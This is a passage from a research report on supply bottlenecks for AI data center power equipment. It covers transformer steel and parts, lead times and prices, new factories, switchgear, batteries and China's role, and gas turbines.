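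The same mills make grain-oriented steel for transformers and non-oriented steel, whose crystals point in all directions, for electric car motors. The Korean steelmaker POSCO doubled its capacity for motor steel in 2017 and planned to make less transformer steel because it was less profitable. In the United States, Allegheny Technologies stopped making grain-oriented steel in 2016, which left AK Steel, now Cleveland-Cliffs, as the only producer.

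China makes 56% of the world's grain-oriented steel and the United States 12.5%, according to Golden. Other leading producers include POSCO and Japan's Nippon Steel. Golden puts Cleveland-Cliffs' capacity at 240,000 tons and North American consumption at 489,000 tonnes. On those numbers, the company could supply 49% of the market, or 45% if the capacity figure is in US short tons.

These figures are hard to reconcile, though. If 240,000 tonnes is 12.5% of world output, the world makes about 1.9 million tonnes and North America uses a quarter of it. Yet North America accounted for only 15% of large transformer sales in 2020. The region may use unusually large amounts of steel in small transformers, or one of the figures may be wrong, so "about half" is a rough estimate.

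The amount of grain-oriented steel available is probably not the main constraint on large transformers. The United States bought about 750 of them in 2019. Even if each had been a 400-ton machine with 160 tons of steel in its core, together they would have needed 120,000 tons, half of Cleveland-Cliffs' capacity. The true figure is much lower, since manufacturers told the U.S. Department of Energy that a core typically weighs around 30 tons. Most grain-oriented steel goes into small transformers, which are far more numerous.

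Quality is a bigger obstacle. Makers of large transformers want a high-permeability grade of steel, which wastes less energy and allows a lighter transformer. They complained that American steel sheets were too narrow and too thick, and the department concluded that Cleveland-Cliffs' technology was outdated. Alimento (2026) argues in *America Makes The Wrong Steel For Its Transformer Supply Chain* that US mills make the wrong kind of steel for transformers. Producing more steel would do little for large transformers unless it was the right grade.

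Glover (2026), in *Feds, Cleveland-Cliffs tout $200M investment in Butler Works*, reports a $200 million investment at Cleveland-Cliffs' mill in Butler, Pennsylvania, after a federal commitment of $75 million. The money is meant to raise output of grid steel, according to WPXI's *Butler steel mill gets millions of dollars to boost production of material* (2026). U.S. Steel's Big River Steel in Arkansas could become a second American source. It makes motor steel and has room for the equipment needed to make grain-oriented steel, including the high-permeability grade.

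### Tap changers, bushings and pressboard

A transformer also needs parts that its maker may not produce. The Department of Energy reviewed each of these parts and found very few domestic suppliers.

| Part | What it does | US makers in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Tap changer | Changes the number of turns in use, which corrects the output voltage | Hitachi Energy, Quality Switch, SPX |
| Bushing | Carries current through the tank wall without touching it | Hitachi Energy, PCORE, Fostoria |
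| Solid insulation | Separates the windings from each other and from the core | Weidmann, Cindus, DuPont |
| Transposed copper conductor | Forms the windings | Two or three firms |

Supply is somewhat less secure than three suppliers for each part would suggest. Hitachi Energy makes its tap changers and bushings at the same site in Alamo, Tennessee, so one fire could interrupt both. Hitachi Energy and SPX also build transformers, so other transformer makers depend on competitors for a part. Most large transformers need an on-load tap changer, which works while current is flowing, but the department's list does not separate these from simpler switches that work only with the power off. The insulation makers are also not interchangeable, because DuPont's Nomex is synthetic rather than pressboard and Weidmann produces only part of its range in Ohio.

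Foreign firms also make all these parts, so buyers have more choice than the count of American makers suggests. But the world market for on-load tap changers is also narrow. Germany's Maschinenfabrik Reinhausen leads it, and its rivals include Hitachi Energy and China's Huaming. Qualitrol, which sells monitoring equipment for transformers, calls the market an oligopoly and attributes about 27% of transformer failures to tap changers. Buyers therefore have good reason to be wary of tap changers from an unfamiliar maker, even when their usual supplier is late.

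Fazal (2026), in *Global Transformer Shortage in 2026*, writes that missing parts can hold back output even when a factory has room to assemble more. Some manufacturers are investing in parts production. POWER's *Transformers in 2026* reports that GE Vernova is spending about $30 million on bushing production in Italy and Hitachi Energy is putting $106 million into the Alamo plant. Both sums are small next to the cost of a transformer factory, so adding capacity for these parts looks cheap.

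### How long buyers wait, and for what

The most often quoted waiting times are 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the step-up units at power plants. Both figures are for the second quarter of 2025 and come from a survey by the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie. The firm's *Making the connection* (2025) gives 143 weeks for step-up units and reports that the wait for power transformers had fallen by 10 weeks in one quarter.

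The big increase in lead times came earlier. *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), by NIAC, a council that advises the US president on infrastructure, cites Wood Mackenzie's averages of about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 in 2024, and its range of 80 to 210 weeks for large units. But *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* (Schwartz, 2024), also written for Wood Mackenzie, puts the 2024 average at about 150 weeks. Because the firm's estimates for that year differ by 30 weeks, a fall of 10 weeks may not mean much.

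Newer figures are less precise. In May 2026, Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) put the wait at more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 months for the largest. Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*, which summarizes Rystad's findings, adds that some large units take three to six years, but that waits have largely stopped growing and could start to shorten within a year. In November 2026, Tuddenham's *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (2026) put the wait at more than two years, while Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* (2026) reported that an order can take more than three. These estimates are compatible, since an average of two and a half years can include many orders that take four.

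Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker whom POWER interviewed, denies that there is a shortage, though a broker has an obvious interest in saying so. Tarver offers a standard substation transformer in 12 to 14 months and blames the delays on utilities, whose rules and approved-vendor lists keep alternative suppliers out. Tarver counts those months from when the buyer approves the engineering drawings, whereas Wood Mackenzie counts from the order, so the two figures exclude different amounts of paperwork.

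The Chinese manufacturer JSHP has reportedly delivered the largest class of transmission transformer to the United States in one year, when some Western factories were quoting three to six years. So the world has spare manufacturing capacity, and part of the Western shortage is a shortage of factories that buyers have approved. Approval matters because large transformers are custom-made, the grid depends on them, and utilities worry about cybersecurity. But buyers can approve new suppliers if their need is urgent enough.

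Transformer prices also rose steeply and then leveled off. Wood Mackenzie estimated in August 2025 that prices had risen 77% since 2019 for power transformers and 45% for step-up units. In May 2026, pv magazine reported that prices had risen roughly 80% over five years. Most of that increase came before 2025, and in 2025 prices for transformers and switchgear rose only 1% to 3%. Recent European orders for units of 50 to 100 MVA cost $30,000 to $35,000 per MVA. At that rate, a 300 MVA unit would cost about $10 million. American buyers may well pay more because of tariffs.

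Part of the price increase is profit. According to Schwartz, manufacturers' margins on power transformers quadrupled between 2020 and 2024, reaching about 20% of the unit cost. If a transformer's price rose from $100 to $175, a 20% margin would be $35, up from between $5 and $9, so at least a third of the increase would have gone to the manufacturers.

Suppliers could charge higher prices because demand had grown. US demand for power transformers rose 119% between 2019 and 2025, and demand for step-up units rose 274%. Fortune describes the step-up figure as a near tripling, but a 274% rise is almost a fourfold increase, so someone has probably confused a rise *of* 274% with a rise *to* 274% of the 2019 level.

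American factories have met only a small part of this demand. In 2019 they built 137 large transformers, while 617 were imported, 82% of the total. *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* (Behr, 2025) cites a Wood Mackenzie estimate that puts the import share in 2025 at 80% for large high-voltage units and 50% for small substation and pole-top models. If the import share for large units has barely changed while purchases have doubled, American output must have doubled too, to about 270 units a year. That is not far below the U.S. Department of Energy's estimate of the industry's full capacity, about 343 units a year, so most of the capacity that was idle in 2019 is probably now in use.

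The main foreign suppliers have also changed. In 2020, Mexico and Canada accounted for 60% of US transformer imports by value, and China for 7%. In 2025, China was among the main sources of units above 100 MVA. Together with Mexico, South Korea and Europe, it supplied 70% of those imports, and imports from Brazil were growing quickly. The figures for the two years cover different ranges of products, so they are not directly comparable.

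The smaller transformers beside each data center building come from a broader industry. They are distribution transformers, the class that supplies buildings and streets. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* cites 34 manufacturers in the US market and 1.5 million units shipped in 2021. But data centers tend to need large three-phase models that stand on a concrete pad, and in 2025 Wood Mackenzie expected the shortage of those to get worse, partly because of data centers.

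### New factories

Manufacturers had reasons to be slow to expand. The housing boom of the mid-2000s created a large market for small transformers, since every new street needed them. US housing starts then fell by about three quarters between 2005 and 2009, and companies that had added capacity lost money on it. Demand for large transformers depended less on housing, but the American factories that made them were still using only about 40% of their capacity in 2019 and earning thin margins, which made it hard to justify a new plant costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

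A plant also takes three years or more to open, so the owner has to believe demand will last. Since 2023, manufacturers have committed nearly $2 billion to North American plants. Schwartz attributes their new willingness to invest to federal spending laws, long-term growth in electricity use and a settled efficiency standard. The table lists the main projects with a published start date, based on reports from POWER, pv magazine and Fazal.

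| Expected start | Plant | What it will add |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | HD Hyundai Electric, Alabama | 30% more US production for the company |
| Early 2027 | Siemens Energy, North Carolina | The company's first US plant for large power transformers |
| 2027 | Eaton, South Carolina | Three-phase transformers |
| 2027–28 | Hitachi Energy, western India | Large power transformers, capacity not disclosed |
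| 2028 | Hitachi Energy, Virginia | Potentially the largest US plant for large power transformers |
| 2028 | GE Vernova, Vietnam | Mainly transformers for long-distance direct-current lines |
| 2029 | Hitachi Energy, Mississippi | More than double the output of the plant it replaces |
| 2030–32 | Siemens Energy, India | 30,000 MVA, equal to a hundred 300 MVA units |

The Mississippi plant takes over production from an older one nearby, so only the increase adds to supply. It also won't build the largest transformers. *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers* (Walton, 2026) gives its range as 10 to 160 MVA, at up to 230,000 volts. A 1-gigawatt campus that connects at 230,000 volts or less could use seven 160 MVA units instead of four 300 MVA ones. It would lose less capacity when one failed, but would need more breakers and land.

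Rystad Energy estimates that the world's roughly 400 power transformer plants could build 4,700 GVA a year in 2025 (a GVA is 1,000 MVA). About 90 GVA of new capacity opened that year, another 200 GVA was due in 2026, and total capacity should grow by more than 10% by 2028. The United States accounts for 35% to 40% of the additions, or about 165 to 190 GVA, and Europe for a little over 50 GVA.

According to a McKinsey estimate in Fazal, Europe and North America needed 914 GVA of power transformers in 2025 and made 566, a gap of 348. If demand there grows at the 3.5% a year that McKinsey expects worldwide, it will rise by about 100 GVA by 2028. New US and European plants would add 215 to 240 GVA by then, if all of them opened on time and ran at full output. The gap would shrink by a third or slightly more, to a little over 200 GVA, which imports would still have to fill.

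### What could replace them

Amorphous metal can replace grain-oriented steel in small transformers. Manufacturers make it by cooling a molten alloy too quickly for crystals to form, and the resulting ribbon takes very little energy to magnetize. In large transformers, the thin, brittle ribbon is hard to handle, and it carries less magnetic flux than steel, so the core would have to be even bigger.

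The Department of Energy proposed an efficiency rule that would have moved nearly 95% of distribution transformers to amorphous cores. Manufacturers objected that they could not convert their lines and would have to build new ones and redesign thousands of models. The final rule, in April 2024, let about 75% of the market keep using grain-oriented steel. McCormick (2026) reports in *Cliffs CEO says grain-oriented steel essential* that the department was reconsidering even that version in August 2026. Using amorphous cores in more small transformers could free grain-oriented steel for large ones, but only after years of investment, and the freed steel would have to be the right grade.

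Refurbished transformers are quicker to obtain, and some developers already use them as a stopgap, but the supply is limited. The U.S. Department of Energy estimates that about 170 large units reach the end of their lives in the United States each year, compared with the 750 the country bought in 2019. Refurbishing all of them would meet less than a quarter of that year's demand. Usually the insulation has worn out, and a rebuilt unit often has a lower rating than before.

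Standard designs look more promising for AI campuses than for utilities. A utility has to match substations it built over many decades, while a company planning several new campuses can choose the same voltage and rating for all of them. Its transformers would then be interchangeable, so its sites could share a few spares. The company could also reserve production slots before choosing a site, which pv magazine reports some developers already do at a premium. Standardization would save time on drawings and documents, but it would not increase the supply of steel, test bays or coil winders.

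Solid-state transformers use almost no grain-oriented steel. Golden reports that they can be up to 14 times smaller and about 40 times lighter than the equipment they replace, partly because one unit also does the work of rectifiers and voltage regulators. The startup Amperesand raised $80 million in 2025 to supply data centers and other customers, and its first commercial deliveries are due in 2026. The technology is moving out of the laboratory, but its production volume is still far below that of the conventional transformer industry, which ships more than a million units a year.

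Golden also expects solid-state transformers to let data centers avoid the queue for grid connections, which seems too optimistic. Solid-state units could ease the shortage of building-level transformers, but a campus would still have to wait for the large transformer at its substation, and the grid operator must study the new load whatever kind of transformer is installed on site.

The change would also replace a dependence on Chinese steel with a dependence on other Chinese materials. A maker could avoid China's gallium by choosing silicon carbide switches, but it would still need magnetic materials, and China makes over 85% of the advanced magnets that Golden lists among the inputs.

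### The five questions for transformers

Supply of finished transformers is not very concentrated. More than 260 companies make power transformers, and in 2019 the four largest held about 35% of the market for all transformers, well below the 50% threshold in Moran's test. Only five of the eight U.S. manufacturers could build a 300 MVA unit domestically in 2022. Steel is far more concentrated, with China alone making more than half of it. Tap changers probably exceed the threshold too, though nobody seems to publish reliable market shares.

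A buyer who loses a supplier of large transformers would need two to four years to get a replacement through the usual channels, or perhaps one year from a Chinese or other unfamiliar factory, plus the time to approve it. The steel is harder to replace. Transformer makers can switch to another existing mill if it produces the grade they need, but a new mill would take years, and its operator would have to master a process that some established steelmakers have failed at commercially.

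Several friendly governments share jurisdiction over the factories. Of the five American manufacturers that could build a 300 MVA unit, two belong to Korean groups and another was half Mexican-owned. Hitachi Energy has a Japanese parent, and Siemens Energy is German. Washington would gain little leverage over China by restricting exports, because American plants don't even meet domestic demand and China has both the factories and the steel to supply itself. Beijing is better placed to disrupt supply by withholding steel or finished units, though Western buyers could turn to Japanese and South Korean mills for steel at a higher price.

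AI accounts for a small share of the market. Thirty 1-gigawatt campuses, each using five 300 MVA transformers, would need 150 in total. That is a fifth of the number the United States bought in 2019, but their combined capacity of 45 GVA is about 1% of what the world's factories can build in a year. The same transformer model could serve a steelworks or a city, so a seller cannot tell from the order alone whether it is supplying an AI company.

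A shortage of large transformers limits how fast the American grid can grow. Wood Mackenzie estimated a 30% shortfall of power transformers in 2025, and a Johns Hopkins model projects continuing shortages to 2030 if demand stays high. Whether the shortage limits AI is less clear, because a developer that orders at the start can often have its own transformers in time. A wait of 128 weeks is about 29 months, and a data center takes 18 to 36 months to build. The utility also needs transformers for its side of the connection. Yury Dvorkin, who led the Johns Hopkins work, told Tuddenham that deliveries will go first to "whoever can pay the highest premium."

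## Switchgear, circuit breakers and batteries

A campus that has all its transformers still can't take power without the breakers and switchgear that protect them. It also needs batteries to keep the computers running through an outage and to steady the load that AI training puts on the grid. Switchgear is scarce because demand has outgrown manufacturing capacity, which is spread across many companies, mostly in friendly countries. Batteries are cheap and plentiful, but China makes most of them and nearly all of one essential ingredient.

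### How a breaker stops a fault

When insulation fails or a tree falls on a line, the current can jump to tens of thousands of amperes. The arc between a breaker's opening contacts can reach 20,000°C. The breaker can put the arc out because alternating current on a 60-hertz grid passes through zero 120 times a second. At that instant the arc receives no energy, and if the breaker cools the gap quickly enough, the gap stops conducting. The grid's voltage then reappears across the gap, often with a sharp spike, and restarts the arc if the gap is still too hot or too short.

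Most high-voltage breakers cool the arc with sulfur hexafluoride, or SF6, an inert gas that insulates very well. In a common design, the breaker's opening movement compresses the gas, the arc's heat raises the pressure further, and a nozzle directs the blast along the arc. The whole operation takes about 40 milliseconds.

Medium-voltage switchgear usually opens its contacts inside a sealed vacuum bottle. With almost no gas present, the arc consists of metal vapor from the contacts, which disperses once the current reaches zero. The bottle is compact, but widening the gap between the contacts adds less and less insulation, so commercial vacuum breakers have reached only about 145,000 volts.

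High-voltage breakers are harder to make than medium-voltage switchgear because they have to hold pressurized gas for decades and then move heavy contacts within a few hundredths of a second. The usual North American type also needs six bushings. *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (Patel, 2026) reports two-year lead times for bushings, which transformer makers also compete for. Making medium-voltage switchgear is closer to ordinary manufacturing. A company that can buy vacuum bottles mostly has to fit breakers, copper bars and relays into cabinets.

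SF6 is also a strong greenhouse gas. *Robust approximation rules for critical electric field of dielectric gas mixtures* (2023) puts its warming effect at about 23,500 times that of carbon dioxide, but notes that in many uses no replacement performs as well. Manufacturers are therefore redesigning some breakers while demand for them grows. A new Mitsubishi Electric plant will let the company move from gas-insulated to vacuum breakers, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, which helped pay for the plant.

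### Waiting for breakers and switchgear

Rystad Energy estimates that buyers in Europe and North America waited two to three years for high-voltage breakers in May 2026, about twice as long as in 2019. Power Peak Digest, which summarized the findings, gives 24 to 32 weeks for standard medium-voltage switchgear, though large custom orders probably take longer. A data center that takes 18 months to build could therefore be finished before its high-voltage breakers arrive, while standard switchgear would arrive with most of a year to spare. Switchgear prices rose 45% to 50% between 2020 and May 2026.

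The campus needs few of these breakers, but its transformers cannot safely operate without them. Large substations often have three breakers for every two lines or transformers, so two incoming lines and four transformers would require nine.

Wait times seem to depend heavily on the buyer. After December 2023, manufacturers told WAPA, a federal agency that runs transmission lines in the American West, that lead times had risen from six months to 4.5 years for breakers up to 245,000 volts and to 5.5 years for the largest, according to the agency's *Supply chains impact power transmission systems*. Yet the average wait in late 2023 was about 151 weeks, or just under three years, according to a Duke University study cited in the Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid*.

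WAPA's purchasing rules may explain much of the difference. Some manufacturers had stopped accepting new customers and were reserving capacity for utilities they dealt with directly, while WAPA had to buy through small contractors. Anthony Allard, head of Hitachi Energy's North American business, gave the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2025) a much milder account, in which waits of a few months had become two to three times longer. *Material and Equipment Unavailability*, from the regional grid reliability organization MRO, mentions waits of more than seven years in some cases for components such as transformers and breakers. An AI company that places large, repeated orders probably gets higher priority from manufacturers than a small utility does.

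Data centers account for much of the new demand. Penrod (2026) reports in *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025* that the American manufacturer Hubbell's sales to data centers rose more than 80% in a year. In *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B*, Marshall (2026) cites a Wood Mackenzie forecast that data centers will make up 40% of the US power equipment market by 2030, up from less than 2% in 2020.

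Manufacturers are responding by expanding capacity. The table lists the main American expansions, based on an announcement by GE Vernova (2026) and reporting by the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and Lee (2026), in *Power equipment makers race to expand US capacity amid AI boom*.

| Company | Place | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | Charleroi, Pennsylvania | $138 million for a plant that makes high-voltage breakers, switchgear and instrument transformers |
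| Hitachi Energy | Mount Pleasant, Pennsylvania | $70 million, partly to double high-voltage equipment capacity |
| Mitsubishi Electric | Beaver County, Pennsylvania | $86 million for a new switchgear plant |
| Hyosung and Quanta | United States | Joint venture, formed in June 2026, for extra-high-voltage breakers |
| LS Electric | Utah and Texas | $240 million by 2030, including a larger switchgear plant |

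The three Pennsylvania projects cost $294 million together, less than 1% of the price of a 1-gigawatt AI campus, so money is unlikely to limit expansion. However, they may compete for the same technicians because all three are in the Pittsburgh region.

### Three jobs for a battery

Backup batteries only have to run the campus for a few minutes. Smoothing out swings in the campus's power demand takes far less energy at a time, but the batteries have to do it constantly. Batteries can also replace some grid power at peak times, which can persuade a utility to connect the campus sooner. The table gives rough figures for a 1-gigawatt campus.

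| Job | Power and time | Energy | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge an outage | 1,000 MW for 5 minutes | 83 MWh | Rarely |
| Smooth a training swing | 250 MW for 10 seconds | 0.7 MWh | Every 20 seconds |
| Cut grid use by a quarter | 250 MW for 4 hours | 1,000 MWh | On days of very high demand |

The 20-second rhythm comes from *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025), which simulates the load of a large training site. Other training runs will have different rhythms. If demand swings between 500 and 1,000 megawatts, a battery can keep the draw from the grid at 750 by supplying 250 megawatts during the ten seconds of high demand and absorbing 250 during the ten seconds of low demand. Without smoothing, the swings can match a frequency at which the grid tends to oscillate, which makes them grow. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center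 Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes a control system to prevent this.

Using the backup batteries to smooth the load would quickly wear them out. Supplying 250 megawatts for half of each day takes 3,000 megawatt-hours a day, equivalent to emptying an 83 megawatt-hour battery 36 times. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) therefore favors a separate, larger battery. Engineers can also add supercapacitors, which store charge without a chemical reaction. Supercapacitors hold little energy but last for far more cycles than a battery, so they can absorb the fastest swings.

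Software can do some of the power smoothing. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying the start of some training jobs by a few seconds so that their peaks do not coincide. If two equal jobs have power cycles of 20 seconds, starting them ten seconds apart would largely cancel the swings in their combined power draw. This works less well when one training run fills the whole campus, because there is no second job to offset it. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) lists other options, including smoothing the AI chips' power draw and putting energy storage in each rack.

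### How far the batteries come from China

Large storage batteries mostly use lithium iron phosphate, or LFP. It costs about 35% less to make than the main nickel-based alternative, lasts longer and is less likely to overheat. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, from the Coalition for a Prosperous America, a group that campaigns for tariffs, cites industry estimates that China makes more than 98% of LFP cells and 99% of the cathode material, the powder that forms a cell's positive electrode.

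American factories have quickly expanded the final stages of battery production. They could assemble about 70 gigawatt-hours of storage systems a year by early 2026, up from 7 in 2023. Production of the cells inside those systems grew from nothing in 2024 to 20 gigawatt-hours, about a third of the domestic market. But these factories have no large source of LFP cathode material outside China. Ford's planned cell plant in Kentucky will also use technology licensed from China's CATL, the world's leading battery maker.

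The amount of storage an AI campus needs depends mostly on whether it has to reduce its grid use for hours at a time. Thirty 1-gigawatt campuses would need only about 2.5 gigawatt-hours of batteries to bridge outages, an eighth of annual US cell output. If each also had to reduce its grid use for four hours, they would need another 30 gigawatt-hours, and their operators would be competing with utilities for the batteries.

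According to the coalition, lead-acid batteries meet about 90% of US demand for uninterruptible power supplies, though the share is probably lower at new AI campuses, where lithium batteries save space. The group warns that lead-acid batteries depend on antimony, which hardens the lead and which China barred from export to the United States in 2024. Many sealed lead-acid batteries use calcium instead, so the group overstates the problem when it calls antimony irreplaceable.

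### The $77 billion import figure

The Coalition for a Prosperous America reports that US imports of transformers, switchgear and lithium-ion batteries rose from $33.2 billion in 2020 to $77.1 billion in 2025.

| Category | 2020 imports | 2025 imports | China's share, 2020 | China's share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | $16.1 billion | $35.4 billion | 27% | 10% |
| Switchgear | $12.3 billion | $21.7 billion | 14% | 6% |
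| Lithium-ion batteries | $4.8 billion | about $20 billion | 44% | 59% |

The columns add up to the group's totals, although its summary gives $30 billion for transformers instead of $35.4 billion. The group credits the Census Bureau for the battery data but calculated the combined total itself.

The bigger problem is that the categories include much besides data-center equipment. The tariff heading for transformers also covers rectifiers, computer power supplies and phone chargers. Even 1,200 large transformers, roughly twice the number the country imported in 2019, would account for only $12 billion at $10 million each. The switchgear heading includes control panels for factory machines but leaves out high-voltage breakers shipped on their own, which have a separate heading. The battery category includes batteries for electric cars. The figures therefore show that imports of electrical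 goods more than doubled, but not how much of the increase went to data centers.

Applying the shares to the dollar values gives US imports from China of about $8 billion in 2020 and $17 billion in 2025. China's share of the total fell only from about 25% to 22%, because growth in batteries offset the decline in other categories. Batteries made up roughly 70% of the imports from China in 2025. China's share of US battery imports peaked at 71% in 2023, before tariffs began to reduce it.

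Other published shares differ. Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment* summarizes a Bloomberg report that puts China's share at more than 40% for batteries and close to 30% in some transformer and switchgear categories. A 30% share of a narrow category is compatible with 10% overall, and the battery figure may cover more types of battery.

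Some Chinese goods may also arrive through other countries. Chinese exports under the transformer heading to Vietnam rose by $1.5 billion between 2020 and 2025, and Vietnam's exports to the United States rose by almost the same amount. The coalition suspects rerouting to avoid tariffs. This is possible, but the similar increases are weak evidence of it because Vietnam's electronics factories also buy Chinese power supplies for their own products. There is stronger evidence that Mexico makes the switchgear it exports, since it shipped $41.5 billion of switchgear to the United States over the period and bought only $0.46 billion from China. Those figures don't show how many Chinese parts were inside the cabinets.

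### The five questions for switchgear and batteries

Many companies can make switchgear. Mexico, Canada, Germany and China supply 61% of US imports, which is above the 50% threshold in Moran's test. But Mexico alone accounts for 40%, and several competing multinationals have factories there. *Solving the Gridlock*, by the American energy think tank RMI, also names Southeast Asia and Europe among the main sources of US grid equipment. A buyer who lost a supplier of standard switchgear could probably replace it within a year. Getting a high-voltage breaker from a new maker would take two or three years, plus any time needed to approve that maker.

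The leading suppliers of switchgear and circuit breakers are mostly based in countries allied with the United States, and none of those governments has an obvious reason to cut it off. The United States could do little harm to China by withholding breakers, since Chinese manufacturers already build them for up to 1.1 million volts. Data centers are becoming a large part of the market, but hospitals and factories use the same equipment. High-voltage breakers are the most likely of this equipment to delay the opening of a finished building, because they take so much longer to arrive than the rest.

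Battery supply is highly concentrated in China at every stage, from cathode powder to finished cells. Nickel-based cells could replace LFP, though they cost roughly 50% more to make by the coalition's figures, and South Korean companies already produce cells in the United States. But China also refines about 68% of the world's nickel and 73% of its cobalt, so switching would shift part of the dependence from cells to refined metals. New cathode plants outside China would take years to match its output.

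Beijing has jurisdiction over most of the suppliers and has already restricted exports of LFP cathode technology, though not of the material itself. A full cutoff would be expensive for Chinese companies, whose profit margins on exported storage systems are three to five times those at home. It would also hurt power grids much more than AI. The IEA forecasts that the world's data centers will have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030, a little more than the 19.6 gigawatts that developers planned to add to the US grid in 2025 alone.

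Batteries probably do not limit AI construction now. Both the coalition and Digital Watch list them among the shortages, but LFP prices have halved in two years, which would be unlikely in a general shortage. Cells that meet American sourcing rules are scarcer. To qualify for certain tax credits, storage projects that start construction in 2026 must get more than half the value of their materials from suppliers without prohibited ties to China or other restricted countries, and the required share will rise. An AI company can give up the credits and buy Chinese cells, as long as both governments allow the sale.

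## Gas turbines and their substitutes

A developer who cannot wait for grid power can burn natural gas at the campus instead. The main attraction is control over when the power starts. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes utilities that promise 500 megawatts for 2027 and later move the date to 2029, often without paying a penalty. Developers of on-site plants mostly aim to start them in 2027 or 2028.

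Gas plants also run at night and take up little land. Two gigawatts of solar panels would cover an area the size of Manhattan, according to Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025).

### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

In a gas turbine, a compressor forces air into a chamber where burning gas heats it. The hot gas expands through rows of blades and turns a shaft, which drives the compressor and a generator. The largest gas turbines, called heavy-duty turbines, are designed for power plants. A combined-cycle plant adds a boiler that uses the turbine's exhaust heat to run a second, steam-driven turbine. An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine adapted to drive a generator, and it reaches the site mostly assembled. A reciprocating engine burns gas in cylinders with pistons, like a large truck engine. A fuel cell produces electricity from gas through a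 chemical reaction, without burning it.

The table gives typical figures. Efficiency is the share of the fuel's energy that becomes electricity.

| Machine | Size of one unit | Efficiency | Units for 1 GW, without spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty turbine with steam turbine | 670 MW | 60–64% | 2 |
| Heavy-duty turbine alone | 450 MW | 40–44% | 3 |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 35 MW | 36–40% | 29 |
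| Reciprocating engine | 3–20 MW | 43–50% | 50–330 |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | 50–60% | Over 3,000 |

Smaller machines generally arrive sooner. Epoch AI found that a small turbine without a steam stage can take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, and a large combined-cycle plant 36 to 48 months. In a few American examples, aeroderivative turbines cost over 50% more than combined-cycle ones. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count engines and fuel cells among the faster options and report that data center operators are buying them aggressively. A site with dozens of small units can also open in stages as they arrive.

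### Three makers and their backlogs

Epoch AI estimates that GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries hold about 85% of the gas turbine market. All three have years of work ahead of them.

| Maker | Backlog in 2026 | Delivery of new orders | Planned output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 122 GW, including reservations | Taking reservations for 2031 | 20 GW a year in late 2026, 24 in 2028, 30 in 2030 |
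| Siemens Energy | 69 GW of orders | Full until fiscal 2028, with 2029 and 2030 filling up | 22 GW a year to 2027, over 30 by 2028 |
| Mitsubishi Heavy | 35 GW, large turbines only | 2028 to 2030 | Double its 2024 capacity |

GE Vernova (2026) published its backlog in October and expects it to reach at least 130 gigawatts by the end of the year. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports the 2031 reservations. The figures for Siemens Energy come from Jaffe (2026) and S&P Global, and those for Mitsubishi from Utility Dive (2026).

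The backlogs are not directly comparable. Turbomachinery International (2026) splits GE Vernova's July total of 116 gigawatts into 53 of firm orders and 63 of slot reservations, which hold a place in the production schedule. Siemens Energy's 69 gigawatts are all orders, so it has more gigawatts on order than GE Vernova. With reservations included, Siemens Energy expected to reach 90 to 100 gigawatts by the end of its fiscal year in September.

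Reservations are also less certain than orders. Developers who apply for grid connections in several places may well also reserve turbines for several projects. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues warn that turbine orders may be near a temporary peak and report that many more turbines are now available for resale.

Production has to rise quickly to meet the schedule. GE Vernova shipped 3 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2026 and would have to ship 5 a quarter to reach 20 gigawatts a year. Mitsubishi is more cautious. It is doubling its capacity but does not plan to double its orders right away, and it is selective about which projects it accepts. The industry has reason for caution because it expanded for an American boom in gas plants around 2000, and orders collapsed a few years later.

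In the meantime, turbine makers can charge more. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian report on the company's results, says GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be nearly 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025.

Published estimates of the lead time for a gas turbine vary widely. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate three to four years, up from about 18 months historically, while Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026), in *AI for AI*, estimate five to seven. Mitsubishi's newest orders will arrive in two to four years, and a GE Vernova slot in 2031 is about five years away. Seven years seems too long for the turbine alone, though it could be the lead time for a whole power plant.

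### Blades and their coatings

The gas entering a modern heavy-duty turbine can reach about 1,600°C, well above the melting point of the nickel alloys in its blades. The blades survive because air flows through channels inside them and a ceramic coating insulates the outside. The fixed vanes that steer gas onto the blades need similar protection.

To cast a blade, a foundry makes a ceramic core in the shape of the cooling channels and molds wax around it in the shape of the blade. Workers dip the wax in ceramic slurry until a thick shell forms, melt the wax out, and pour in molten alloy under vacuum. For blades in the hottest parts of the turbine, they draw the mold slowly out of the furnace so that the metal solidifies from one end to the other, forming a single crystal or a few long ones. Ordinary cast metal has many small crystals and tends to crack along the boundaries between them under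 load at high temperatures. After casting, workers dissolve the core with chemicals and inspectors X-ray the blade for flaws. Large blades are especially difficult to cast because stray crystals have more chances to form.

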